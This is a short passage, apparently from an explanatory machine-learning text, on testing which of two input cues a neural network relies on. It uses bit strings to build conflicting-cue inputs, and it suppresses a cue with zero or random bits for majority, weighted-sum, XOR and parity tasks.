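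The final tests are straightforward with bit strings because the experimenter can construct every combination of the two cues, including the intended-only inputs that Lovering and colleagues had trouble writing in English, and count which cue the network follows when they conflict. To suppress a cue, the experimenter can set its bits to zero, halfway between −1 and +1. For the majority and the weighted sum, this puts the input exactly on the decision boundary, so it favours neither label. For XOR and parity, a network may respond to zeros arbitrarily, so it is safer to repeat the test with random bits instead of zeros and check that the two methods agree.
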